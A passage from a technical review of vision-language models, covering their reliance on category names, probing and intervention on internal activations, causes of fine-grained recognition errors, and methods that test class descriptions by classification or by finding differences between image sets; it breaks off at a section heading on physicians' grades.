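If models rely this heavily on names, they should do worse on things without one. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLMs Need Words* with a matching task. The model sees one image with a marked reference point and a second with four marked points, and has to choose the one that corresponds to the reference. In photographs of two bicycles, the reference might be the pedal, which has a name, or the junction of two frame tubes, which has no common one. The researchers sorted about 23,000 such questions by whether the reference point had a well-known name.

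They also built two controlled versions. In one, the model matched either familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, or randomly generated squiggles. In the other, it matched either faces of celebrities it could name or faces of people who don't exist. An image generator made new pictures for both groups of faces, so its quirks would affect both equally.

Each model answered once directly and once with a chain of thought. As a third test, the researchers bypassed the written answer. They took the language model's internal vectors for a small square around each point and chose the option whose vectors were most similar to those of the reference. This needs no training, and it shows whether the information for a correct match is present inside the model. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent, were as follows (chance is 25, and the last column is for the layer that did best):

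| Task | Items | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts | With a name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts | Without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Shapes | Familiar | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shapes | Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Faces | Celebrities | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Faces | Unknown | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The squiggles are the clearest case. Comparing the model's internal vectors gave the right match 86% of the time, while its best written answers were right 57% of the time. Gemma 3 12B had a larger gap, with 89% for vectors and 43% for written answers. On familiar shapes, both models' written answers were as accurate as vector comparison, or nearly so.

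The results on faces are weaker evidence because the internal vectors also did much worse on unknown faces, so part of the difficulty arose before any words were involved. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between internal vectors and written answers was almost the same for unknown faces (8.4 points) as for celebrities (7.6). Two of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-2B, even had a larger gap on object parts with names, though both were close to chance when they answered directly.

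Shahgir and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to pick the painting in the same style as another one. With a chain of thought, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 73% of the time for painters it could identify and 37% of the time for the others. Here too, the internal vectors did worse on the painters the model couldn't identify, who may have less distinctive styles.

The chains of thought show how the failures happen. For an aircraft's nose cone, Qwen3-VL-2B named the reference point and every option, then chose the option with the same name. For an unnamed point on a car, it placed two of the four options on "the top of the rear window" and chose one of them, but that point was at the bottom of the window. For a squiggle, it described a "roof-like" structure at the top and attributed the same structure to only one option. Each description reads like careful observation, so someone who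 had only the text would have no reason to doubt it.

### Where the name appears inside the model

A category's name can be present inside the model before it writes anything. Shahgir and colleagues took the vectors for parts of an image at earlier layers and applied the model's final conversion from vectors to words, a method called the *logit lens*. For a star in Gemma 3 12B, the first 30 or so layers gave unrelated words such as "and". Later layers gave rough descriptions such as "triangle" and "pointed", then "star" at about layer 34, and then "five". For part of a squiggle, the method gave "legs". For a photo of the singer Jungkook, it gave his name and then "BTS", his group. A face doesn't show which group someone belongs to, so this information must come from the language model's training.

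Withholding a category's name from the prompt therefore offers limited protection against descriptions that come from the name instead of the image. If "star" can lead to "five" inside the model, a species name can presumably lead to the features that field guides list for it.

Shahgir and colleagues then tested whether a lack of names was the problem. They fine-tuned two small models to name squiggles, using single-image tasks so that the models didn't practise matching across two images, and then gave them the matching task. The table shows direct answers, in percent.

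| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings, such as "5F1FT3" | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names, such as "John" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Object names, such as "brick" | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every set of names helped, even meaningless strings. But the training also made the shapes' internal vectors easier to match, so the gain may come partly from better visual features, not only from having a word to compare.

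After this training, Qwen3-VL-2B called a squiggle "a stack of bricks", described it as a rectangular block with a roof, and chose the option that it also called a stack of bricks, which was apparently the right match. The label helped the model match the shapes, but the description came from the ordinary meaning of a name that the researchers had assigned arbitrarily. The training may have encouraged this, since one task asked for a description of a named shape, and the expected answer for "John" was the name's Latin origin.

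The models also improved without names when the researchers fine-tuned them on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle images. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 29% to 99% on new squiggles of the same complexity, and from 29% to 91% on medium-sized mazes, which were not in its training data. It couldn't have learned names for those mazes, so it had probably learned to compare shapes more directly. Accuracy fell to around 62% on the most complex squiggles and mazes.

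The benefit carried over unevenly to other tasks. Qwen3-VL-2B gained 19 points on unknown faces and 13 on celebrities. On object parts, it gained 16 points for named parts and only 6 for unnamed ones, which widened a gap that the training might have been expected to close. Of these tests, the closest to explaining what sets two categories apart asked the model to describe small differences between two computer-generated scenes. Its score there, given by a judge model, rose only from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10.

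### Reading information out of the model

Comparing vectors by similarity can miss information that is present in a less convenient form. A more common method is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays unchanged. For an activation vector **h**, the probe computes

ŷ = argmax(W**h** + **b**),

where the matrix W and the vector **b** are learned from labelled examples. The row of W for each class assigns a weight to every number in **h**, and the class with the highest total wins. If the probe labels new images correctly, the activations contain information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

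Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, used probes to study how models process diagrams. Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about diagrams of five lettered nodes connected by arrows, and the researchers trained probes to extract the same answers from its vision encoder and its language model. Early probes detected any colour in their part of the image instead of finding the right node. To prevent this, the researchers added training diagrams in which the node or arrow in question was missing, and trained the probes to classify it as absent.

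The model correctly answered 81% of questions about an arrow's colour, but only 53.9% about which way an arrow pointed and 55.9% about whether a path of several arrows connected two nodes. Chance is 50% for the last two. Probes could still extract information about both direction and connection with better than chance accuracy. On flowcharts, the model scored exactly 50% on both the direction and connection questions, and probes again did better.

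The probes found little information about paths, and Yoshida and colleagues describe that signal as weak. Throughout the vision encoder, the probes' accuracy on properties of arrows stayed close to chance. The researchers also report the score from the best of many positions in each layer, and with 200 test diagrams per layout, the score at any one position can be several points too high by luck. The probes did better when applied to the words in the question that named the node or arrow, which suggests that the language model gathers information about whatever the question mentions. Some of that information about arrow direction evidently never reached the answer.

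### Why a successful probe isn't enough

A probe is a separate classifier trained on a model's activations with its own labels, so it may find a pattern that no later part of the model uses. It may also rely on something other than the feature it is supposed to detect. For example, a probe for "hollow stem" might be trained on photographs of dandelions and cat's-ears. Every dandelion has a hollow stem and no cat's-ear does, so the probe can succeed by recognising leaves or flower heads, even in photographs that don't show the stem.

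To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Yoshida and colleagues substituted an average activation at every position where a probe had beaten chance and, as a control, at the same number of random positions. For node shape, the targeted replacement lowered the model's accuracy by up to 56 points more than the random one, so the model did use information at those positions.

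The test was uninformative for arrow direction and paths, because the model's accuracy was already near chance and could hardly drop further. The model correctly answered 81% of questions about whether two nodes were connected at all, so its accuracy could have dropped substantially, but the targeted replacement lowered it by at most 2.5 points more than the random one did. The model probably got the information about connections from positions where the probes hadn't found it.

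de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, make the same objection to trained probes and propose building the probe from the model itself. They fix a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and calculate how a small change in the image vectors would change the model's next word. This gives a linear approximation of what the language model does with the image when it answers that question. It detected colours, materials and shapes better than ordinary probes trained on equally few images, though it did worse on object names. The same calculation shows how to alter the image vectors so that the model reports another colour, which tests directly whether the answer depends on them.

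### Three causes of a missing feature

Suppose a model labels a cat's-ear as a dandelion and doesn't mention its forked stem. The fork may be missing from the vision encoder's output, or it may be present but not lead to the right words. Or the language model may have learned too little about cat's-ear for the fork to matter. Studies of fine-grained classification provide evidence for each cause, mostly by testing for the category rather than for single features.

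A model's visual features may not encode the detail that distinguishes one category from another. Yu and colleagues compared models' answers with probes on their visual features. A probe on Qwen2.5-VL's features identified the exact type of aircraft in a photograph 62% of the time, and a probe on InternVL3's features did so 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that the features are a limiting factor here. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95% of multiple-choice questions about the same aircraft correctly, but it chose from only a few options, while the probe had to choose from the full list of types.

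More detail can disappear in the connector. Yu and colleagues found that probes trained after LLaVA's connector were less accurate than probes trained before it, by an average of 3.4 points across five datasets and by 6.6 points for birds. Retraining the connector with specific category names instead of general captions recovered part of the loss. Accuracy on dog breeds, for example, rose from 78.1% to 80.7%, compared with 81.2% before the connector.

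**The detail was encoded but not tied to words.** Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for aircraft photographed from above. A probe on Qwen3-VL's features was right 96% of the time, while the model answered 71% of multiple-choice questions and 63% of true/false questions correctly. The probe's task was also harder, which strengthens the result. But unlike the model, the probe had learned the categories from labelled examples. Yu and colleagues suspect that such aircraft are rare in the training data. If so, this is partly a case of little-known categories.

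Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, avoided both problems. They compared multimodal models with the matching models that supplied their vision encoders, since a matching model can classify without new labelled examples. Given the same five options, the multimodal model Molmo (2024) averaged 68.4% on four datasets, while the CLIP model that supplied its encoder scored 86.7%. Qwen2-VL, the best of the 15 models tested, was 4.6 points behind its encoder. The encoders' output was evidently good enough to connect many images with the right names, but the multimodal models failed to use it fully.

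He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Boosting the Power of Fine-Grained Visual Recognition*, also conclude that the problem in Idefics2, an open model from 2024, is poor alignment between images and category names. They reason that the model apparently has both the visual information and the knowledge it needs. Probes on its last layer identified 95.0% of cats and dogs by breed, almost as many as probes on the encoder of a matching model (95.3%). To test its knowledge, the researchers had it write 200 descriptions of each breed from the name, removed the names, and trained a probe to identify the breed from the model's internal vectors for each description. The probe was right 92.5% of the time.

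The knowledge test shows that a model's descriptions differ from breed to breed, but not that they are correct. If a model always described beagles as blue, the probe would still classify its beagle descriptions perfectly. The direct evidence for misalignment is also thin, since it consists mainly of a two-dimensional plot in which images and names lie far apart. The researchers' own model, trained to bring images, descriptions and names closer together, scored an average of 10.9 points higher than Idefics2 on six datasets, but it also received extra training in classification.

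**The category is little known.** Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA's accuracy on true/false questions ranged from about 30% for some bird species to nearly 90% for others. After fine-tuning on data with equal numbers of examples per species, it did well on all of them, so the difficult species weren't inherently hard to recognise. Because these species hardly appeared in LLaVA's original image training, the researchers attribute the uneven accuracy to what the underlying language model had learned from text. That seems likely, but fine-tuning on labelled photographs both teaches new names and connects them to images, so its success is also consistent with the second cause.

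The causes often occur together. When Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 with different parts, a better language model added 7.5 points on fine-grained classification and about as much on general questions. A better vision encoder added 4.5 points on fine-grained classification and 1.2 on general questions, provided the connector had been trained first. Training the language model along with the connector in that first stage added another 5.5 points on fine-grained classification.

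### Telling the causes apart

A wrong answer about a photograph is compatible with all three causes, so separating them takes several tests. For the forked stem of cat's-ear, the expected results would be as follows if only one cause were at work:

| Test | Never encoded | Not tied to words | Category little known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe for forked stems on the encoder's output | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
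| Ask whether the stem in the photograph forks | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Ask for the features of cat's-ear, without a photograph | Right | Right | Wrong or generic |
| Describe the plant in words and ask for its name | Right | Right | Wrong |

The probe's training photographs should include several species with forked stems and several without, so that it can't succeed by recognising a single species. A failed probe wouldn't be conclusive either, because information can be spread over several positions or stored in a form that a linear probe can't extract, as Yoshida and colleagues point out.

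In a variant of the second cause, the model can describe the fork and state that cat's-ear has one, but still fails to name the plant from the photograph. Asking for the features before the name should then help. In Kim and Ji's study, this raised GPT-4V's accuracy on wildlife species from 19% to 53%. LLaVA-1.5 13B stayed below 2%, which suggests that something else caused its errors.

Kim and Ji came closest to running all four tests on one model, LLaVA-1.5. Their probes also lost accuracy after the connector, but they identified whole categories rather than individual features, so they can't show whether a detail such as the dragonfly's green stripes reached the language model.

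## Testing a description by classifying with it

A class description can sound right and still be wrong or useless. One way to check it is to give it to a classifier. If the description captures what sets dandelions apart, the classifier should distinguish them from cat's-ears better with the description than without it. This test needs only labelled photographs, with no reference text, judge model or expert. In its simplest form, however, accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to what the description claims.

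### Scoring a photograph against a list of features

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, a text-only language model from 2020, which features are useful for distinguishing each category in a photo. The list that GPT-3 wrote became the category's description. CLIP, the matching model that compares images with sentences, then scored each photograph against each feature. For an image x and a category c with the feature list D(c), the score is

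s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x), summed over the features d in D(c),

where |D(c)| is the number of features and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between the image and a sentence of the form "hen, which has a beak". The category with the highest score becomes the label. Because the score is an average, lists can differ in length, and a photograph can still match its category when one of the features is out of view. Every sentence includes the category's name because many features are relative. As Menon and Vondrick point out, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

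Here is an example with invented similarities for a photograph of a dandelion:

| "Dandelion, which has ..." | Similarity | "Cat's-ear, which has ..." | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| an unbranched stem | 0.31 | forked stems | 0.26 |
| a single flower head | 0.29 | several flower heads | 0.27 |
| jagged leaves | 0.27 | hairy leaves | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.29 | Average | 0.27 |

The label is "dandelion", and the stem had the highest score. Menon and Vondrick regard such a table as a built-in explanation, from which a reader can learn that the model labelled an image a tiger because of its stripes rather than its tail. A reader can check the arithmetic, but a high score for "dandelion, which has an unbranched stem" can come entirely from the word "dandelion". Suppose that "dandelion" alone would have scored 0.30 and "cat's-ear" alone 0.27. The names would then have produced the same label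 by a wider margin, and adding the features only narrowed it.

Reported accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.5% to 63.0% with the smallest version of CLIP tested and from 73.0% to 76.2% with the largest. Accuracy rose by up to 7.2 points on satellite images, but by only 0.4 to 1.8 points on 200 bird species, where one would expect a good description to matter a lot.

Two smaller experiments suggest that the text did influence the classification. Menon and Vondrick added photographs of the word game Wordle and of the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, both of which became widely known after CLIP's training. With GPT-3's features, the system found them all. With only the names, CLIP found none of the Wordle images and a tenth of the ship images, and the one ship it found had its name written on the hull. In the other experiment, the researchers added clothing such as dashikis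 and kimonos to the features for "wedding", which mostly had the groom in a tuxedo. The system then recognised many more weddings from other cultures.

They also report several kinds of failure. GPT-3 listed the taste and smell of jackfruit, which a photograph can't show. It described a wasp when the category was "Vespa", the scooter, because *vespa* is Italian for wasp. CLIP's ten best image matches for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" included two of Chow Chows, a dog breed whose Chinese name contains the word for lion.

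### Random words raise accuracy as much

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the features themselves caused these gains. They first corrected the baseline. Menon and Vondrick had compared their sentences with the bare category name, but CLIP does better with a standard sentence such as "A photo of a hen." When both sides of the comparison began with "A photo of a", the gain on ImageNet shrank from 4.5 points to 1.1.

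Then they replaced the features with random words or characters. Their system, WaffleCLIP, adds these to the category name, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud." They also tried giving every category the same randomly chosen features, and giving each category another category's complete list. The table shows accuracy in percent for their smallest transformer-based CLIP model. The average covers eight datasets.

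| Text after the category's name | Average | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3 | 62.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3's features for the category | 58.6 | 63.1 | 52.5 |
| Random words and characters | 58.6 | 63.3 | 52.4 |
| The same random features for every category | 58.2 | 62.9 | 52.6 |
| Another category's features | 55.0 | 59.6 | 52.5 |

Random text matched the features on average. With two other versions of CLIP, the features were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points. WaffleCLIP averaged over more sentences, 30 for each category, but the number of sentences can't explain the result in the fourth row. There, each category had as many features as GPT-3 had written on average, and all categories shared the same features, so these could not favour any category. They still recovered about two thirds of the gain.

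Roth and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to averaging. CLIP's vector for a sentence depends on the category and also on incidental details of the wording. As a simplified model, write the vector for the i-th sentence about a category as

vᵢ = c + eᵢ,

where c is common to all sentences about the category and eᵢ is the effect of the particular wording. The average of n such vectors is c + (1/n) Σ eᵢ. If the wording effects are independent and have variance σ², the variance left in the average is σ²/n, so with 30 wordings it falls to a thirtieth. The average is then a cleaner stand-in for the category, whether or not any of the sentences is true.

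Averaging improves accuracy only if the wording varies. When Roth and colleagues added random noise directly to the vector of a single sentence, accuracy never rose above the baseline. That fits the simplified model, because averaging many noisy copies of one vector gives back that vector, including the effect of its wording.

The last row of the table shows that the features have some effect on CLIP's classifications, since swapping whole lists lowered average accuracy to 2.3 points below the plain name. On ImageNet, a hen might receive the features of a truck, and those sentences pull the average away from hens. But on the fine-grained task of classifying 200 bird species, CLIP was equally accurate whether each species had its own features or another's. The original experiment therefore provides no evidence that any of GPT-3's bird descriptions were correct.

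Roth and colleagues also tried using only the best-matching feature of each category instead of the average. Accuracy fell slightly below that of the plain category name, which they interpret as a sign that CLIP can't use the features' meaning. This argument is weaker than the others because a single score is noisier than an average, and a category with a long list of features has more chances to score high by luck.

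Some added text did help because of what it meant. Naming the general kind of thing, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", raised the average to 59.0% without any features, higher than with GPT-3's features. This clarifies ambiguous names, such as "boxer" for a dog breed, but doesn't describe anything. On car models, GPT-3's features lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 57.1%. Roth and colleagues suspect that two BMW models were given much the same generic BMW features, which moved their vectors closer together.

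### The descriptions that matching models prefer

Averaging doesn't explain everything, because some texts help much more than others. *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024) searched for the texts that matching models score highest. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model, to describe categories. The reward was the average similarity between a description and photographs of its category, minus a penalty for drifting too far from normal text. They repeated this for seven matching models and six fine-grained datasets, and compared the resulting 25 descriptions per category with 80 generic templates such as "a photo of a [category]". The trained descriptions gave higher accuracy in 33 of the 42 combinations, so the researchers analysed those 33.

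ChatGPT separated the descriptions that give some information about the category from those that don't, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the name. In 10 of the 33 cases, the uninformative descriptions accounted for almost all of the improvement, and in another 16 they raised accuracy considerably on their own. Many of the informative descriptions gave facts that no photograph shows directly, such as the continent where a bird lives. In 15 of the 19 cases where informative descriptions clearly helped, these non-visual facts were the main factor or a large one.

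CLIP classified flowers with 63.3% accuracy using the generic sentences, 66.9% using descriptions of the flower's appearance and 73.5% using informative descriptions that didn't mention its appearance. Averaging can't explain the ten-point gain, since the baseline averaged more sentences. The non-visual descriptions may have helped by supplying a second name for the flower. The paper's examples include "*Muscari* sp." for grape hyacinth and "*Helleborus* spp." for lenten rose, and CLIP's preferred descriptions mentioned the flower's family more often than any other attribute. Web pages with photographs of flowers often give the Latin name, so CLIP may have learned it better than the English one.

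The wording that improves accuracy differs between matching models. Adding "Click to enlarge." to the standard sentence raised the accuracy of SigLIP, a matching model from 2023, from 77.2% to 78.2% on dog breeds, but lowered CLIP's from 58.5% to 58.3%. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suggest that SigLIP was trained on more text of this kind, though its training data isn't public.

These results undermine the simple test, because a description could improve accuracy through a phrase from a photo website or a Latin name. They don't show how often a matching model relies on such phrases in ordinary use. The reward increased with similarity to photographs of the right category and didn't penalise similarity to the wrong ones, so training didn't directly encourage distinguishing features. ChatGPT's sorting also agreed with the researchers' judgment only 86% to 88% of the time.

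### Describing the difference from a particular alternative

A reasonable reply is that the descriptions were poor, and that better ones would beat random words. GPT-3 wrote each list without knowing which other categories the classifier had to consider. Esfandiarpoor and Bach (2024), in *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions*, give the example of a sparrow. Its brown colour distinguishes it from a goldfinch, but wrens are brown too, so for a wren the useful feature is the sparrow's conical bill. This is the same dependence on the alternative as in the likelihood ratio. Their method, FuDD, works as follows:

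1. CLIP scores the photograph against ordinary sentences with the category names, and the system keeps the ten or so categories with the highest scores.
2. For every pair of these categories, a language model writes paired captions about one visible difference, such as "a black-footed albatross, with a yellow bill" and "a laysan albatross, with a pink bill".
3. Each category's new description consists of all its captions from these pairs.
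4. CLIP classifies the photograph again, choosing only among the remaining categories.

FuDD with captions by GPT-3.5 (March 2023 version) was more accurate than lists written with Menon and Vondrick's method, by an average of 1.4 points with a small CLIP model and 2.4 points with a large one. The 2.4-point average includes a 14-point gain on satellite images, and it falls to about 1.4 without them.

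FuDD uses more sentences than the simple lists, so averaging might explain this as well. Esfandiarpoor and Bach tested that by comparing FuDD's captions with captions about features irrelevant to the categories in question, padding both sets to control for the number of sentences. The captions about relevant differences did better in all 18 comparisons (nine datasets with two CLIP models each), by about one point on average and by 1.4 points on birds with either model.

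The FuDD paper also compares its method with WaffleCLIP's published results, using an older CLIP model. FuDD was more accurate on seven of eight datasets, averaging 57.0% compared with WaffleCLIP's 55.2%. A description's meaning can therefore help when the description addresses the right alternatives, but a gain of one or two points is small next to the accuracy CLIP achieves with the category name alone.

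A hand check in the same paper is more informative about explanations than most of the accuracy figures. Esfandiarpoor and Bach read a sample of paired descriptions of satellite images written by Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. They judged 82% of the descriptions correct, but only 19% of the pairs helpful for telling the two categories apart. For farmland and water, Llama 2 had written "a type of land cover with cropland" and "a type of land cover with water", which only restate the names. After fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's captions for other images, it described farmland as brownish with a rough texture and water as bluish with a smooth texture. The share of correct descriptions rose to 91%, and that of helpful pairs to 48%.

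The large CLIP model's classification accuracy was 56.8% with a plain sentence containing the category name, 37.8% with the original Llama 2 descriptions, and 61.2% with the descriptions Llama 2 wrote after fine-tuning. The original descriptions were mostly true but seldom distinguished one category from another, and they made the classifier much less accurate than it was with no description. For the small CLIP model, even the improved descriptions gave slightly lower accuracy than the plain sentence (39.1% against 40.9%).

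### Leaving out the name

When a description includes the category's name, classification accuracy depends mostly on the name, which hides differences between good and bad descriptions. In *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write two kinds of description. Ordinary descriptions answer Menon and Vondrick's question about one category, while comparative descriptions answer a question about what distinguishes the category from each of several others with similar names. CLIP then used these descriptions to classify images from 13 datasets, first with the category's name in every sentence and then without it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

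| Description | Average | Birds | Pets | Cars | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the name | 59.1 | 53.6 | 85.3 | 59.1 | 41.4 |
| Comparative, with the name | 60.0 | 54.1 | 87.4 | 59.3 | 42.9 |
| Ordinary, without the name | 23.7 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 13.2 | 38.4 |
| Comparative, without the name | 34.7 | 18.6 | 35.8 | 28.7 | 46.2 |

Without the names, accuracy on birds with the ordinary descriptions fell from 53.6% to 4.5%. Random guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, so the descriptions contained some information, but rarely enough to identify the bird. With the names, comparative descriptions beat ordinary ones by 0.9 points on average, less than the gain from adding random words to the plain name. Without the names, they were ahead by 11 points, and on birds they were four times as accurate.

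The results differ for the satellite images because their category names, such as "Residential" and "Industrial", are vague. On these images, the comparative descriptions did better without the names than with them.

Part of the 11-point difference may come from the number of features, since the comparative method collects them from many comparisons. When Lee and colleagues limited both kinds of description to five randomly chosen features, with the names included, the difference was 0.35 points. They don't report the same control without the names. Even with the name removed from the start of a sentence, other details could still reveal it, such as a mention of the maker's badge in a description of a car.

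A low score in this test can result from CLIP's limitations instead of a flaw in the description. "Conical bill" is useful to a bird watcher, but it only helps CLIP if CLIP has learned what a conical bill looks like. The 18.6% on birds is therefore best read as a measure of how useful the description is to CLIP. Lee and colleagues noticed another limit with cars and aircraft, where GPT-4o sometimes listed seats and engines, which can be seen on real vehicles but rarely appear in the photographs.

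*Help Me Identify* (Sampat, Patel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the matching model with models that answer questions about images. GPT-3 described a bird species in one, three or five phrases, and a fixed template turned each phrase into a question, such as "Does the bird in the image have black eyes?" The image model never received the species' name. If it answered "yes" to most of the questions, the system labeled the image as showing that species.

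The best of the three image models, BLIP (2022), was right 54.3% of the time when asked whether the picture showed the named species, where chance is 50%. Replacing the name with one description from GPT-3 raised its accuracy to 71.0%, apparently because BLIP had learned few of the names. Accuracy fell to 62.2% with three phrases and 60.5% with five.

Sampat and colleagues report that this beats Menon and Vondrick's system, which they list at 65.3%. The comparison isn't fair, because the 65.3% is for choosing one species out of 200, which is far harder than answering a yes/no question. A yes/no test is also easy to pass when the other picture shows a very different bird, because "bright red" is then enough to tell the two apart. GPT-3's phrases were often too general to pass a harder test. Of its 600 phrases for 200 species, only 262 were unique. "Small" described 34 species, and "white belly"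 described 29.

The researchers' main example also shows how a wrong description can pass the test. GPT-3 described the cardinal as "bright red", with a "long pointed beak" and "black eyes". A cardinal's beak is short, thick and cone-shaped. But under majority voting, a photograph of a cardinal still matches on colour and eyes, so the false claim doesn't change the result. In other cases, a false claim lowered accuracy. Accuracy for the vermilion flycatcher was 97.3% with one description and 50.7% with three phrases, one of which gave it a white eye ring that Sampat and colleagues identify as an error. Classification accuracy measures the whole list, so finding the wrong phrases would require testing each one separately.

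### Finding differences between two sets of images

In all these tests, the language model writes its descriptions without looking at the photographs that the classifier has to sort. A different approach starts from the photographs. Given one set of dandelions and one of cat's-ears, a model proposes differences between the sets, and a second model checks each proposal on many more images. Dunlap and colleagues introduced this as VisDiff in 2024. As Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, VisDiff has two parts:

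- The proposer sees a small sample. An image model, BLIP-2, writes a caption for each picture, and GPT-4 reads the captions and suggests what is more common in the first set.
- The ranker sees everything. CLIP measures how well every image in both sets matches each suggestion, and the suggestion that best separates the sets comes first.

Dunlap and colleagues also built a benchmark for the task with 187 pairs of image sets, in which the correct difference is known.

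Truetsch and colleagues updated the method with newer open models and applied it to photographs from self-driving cars. Their proposer is Qwen3-VL-30B (2025), which can process many images at once and so doesn't need the captions. It received 20 images from each set, suggested ten differences, and repeated this twice with new samples. The ranker is the largest version of SigLIP 2. Because a street scene contains too many things to compare, they cut out individual cars, pedestrians and other objects, with some surroundings, and marked each object with a red box.

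The ranker's score for a suggested difference h is the AUROC (the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image from the first set matches h better than a randomly chosen image from the second:

AUROC(h) = P(similarity of a to h > similarity of b to h),

where a comes from the first set, b comes from the second, and a tie counts as half. A value of 0.5 means that the description doesn't separate the sets, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

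The benchmark has three parts: images from web searches, driving photographs sorted by existing annotations, and driving photographs sorted by CLIP. A judge model compared each suggestion with the known difference and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The table shows the average score of the top-ranked suggestion and of the best among the top five. In the one-step version, Qwen3-VL saw 100 images from each set and both proposed and ranked the differences, with no separate check.

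| Method | Web, top 1 | Web, top 5 | Annotated, top 1 | Annotated, top 5 | CLIP-sorted, top 1 | CLIP-sorted, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and ranker | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| One step | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

These are good results for a task with no list of possible answers. The judge's scores matched a person's for 80% of about 1,000 suggestions on the older benchmark, so small differences between methods don't mean much. The annotated sets were hard partly because people also find some of their differences hard, such as the difference between a parked car and a stopped car with a driver inside.

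The separate check matters because the one-step version can describe a difference that doesn't exist. When Truetsch and colleagues swapped half the images between the two sets, so that the sets no longer differed statistically, the one-step version still reported the original difference in 35% of cases. They think it detected two clusters of images within the mixture and described what separated them. The ranker largely prevents this error, because a description that fits both sets equally well scores about 0.5.

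Both versions have trouble finding rare differences. When the researchers mixed unrelated images into the sets, accuracy held up until about half of each set was unrelated, then dropped quickly. In one of the driving datasets, only 42 of 784,444 vehicles are ambulances, and none of the methods could reliably find anything close to that rare.

The score itself contributes to this. Suppose that a feature occurs in a share p of the first set and q of the second, and that the ranker detects it perfectly but responds to nothing else. Then

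AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q) / 2.

The invented white streak, which occurs in 5% of dandelions and 0.05% of cat's-ears, would have an AUROC of about 0.52. Notched petals, found in 80% of one species and 20% of the other, would have an AUROC of 0.80, even though their likelihood ratio is only 4 and the streak's is 100. AUROC is higher for features that separate many of the images, so ranking by it can put a rare but nearly conclusive sign far down the list.

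### What a checked difference leaves open

Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore's Queenstown with pedestrians in Boston's Seaport district. Five of the top eight suggested differences concerned construction, such as people in work vests, and another was that people wore T-shirts. The researchers found support for all eight in the dataset's annotations or in outside sources such as public statistics. The T-shirt difference, for example, fits the average yearly temperatures, which are 27.8 °C in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston.

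At least three of the eight differences are slight, with an AUROC of only about 0.54 or 0.55. By the formula above, a perfectly detected feature with a score of 0.547 would be 9 percentage points more common in one set than in the other. That difference is useful to someone planning to test cars in Singapore, but it would not reliably show where a given pedestrian was photographed.

The check shows that the description fits one set of photographs better than the other, but not why. Construction workers may be common in Queenstown generally, or there may have been a building site on the route while the cars were recording. Similarly, if most of the dandelion photographs come from lawns and most of the cat's-ear photographs from roadsides, "flowers on mown grass" will pass the check with a high score. That description is true of these photographs, but it would fail on a photograph of a dandelion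 by the road.

More photographs from the same sources won't reveal this, because they have the same backgrounds. Isolating the plant from its background helps somewhat, but Truetsch and colleagues kept some of the surroundings because certain differences need context. A better check would use photographs in which each plant grows in both places. If the description still separates the two plants, the lawn can't be the reason.

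The ranker is also a matching model and has the tendencies that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found. It might score "flowers with hollow stems" highly on dandelion photographs because those words often appear with dandelions on the web, even though a photograph can't show that an uncut stem is hollow. Checking suggestions against annotations or field guides, as the Singapore comparison did in part, guards against this better than using a second matching model.

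One can also apply the same method to a classifier's decisions by comparing the photographs it labels "dandelion" with those it labels "cat's-ear". If mown grass separates these sets much better than it separates the two species, the classifier may be using the background. This gives a clue to what the classifier actually uses, which none of the tests with feature lists provides, but it is only a correlation. Confirming it would require replacing the grass in the photographs and checking whether the labels change.

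## Correct labels with wrong reasons in medicine and species identification

Testing a description with a classifier can miss a false claim if the rest of the description is good enough. A specialist can check each claim separately. Several studies in medicine and field biology, which have such specialists, compare a model's answers with its description of the image.

### Physicians' grades for GPT-4V

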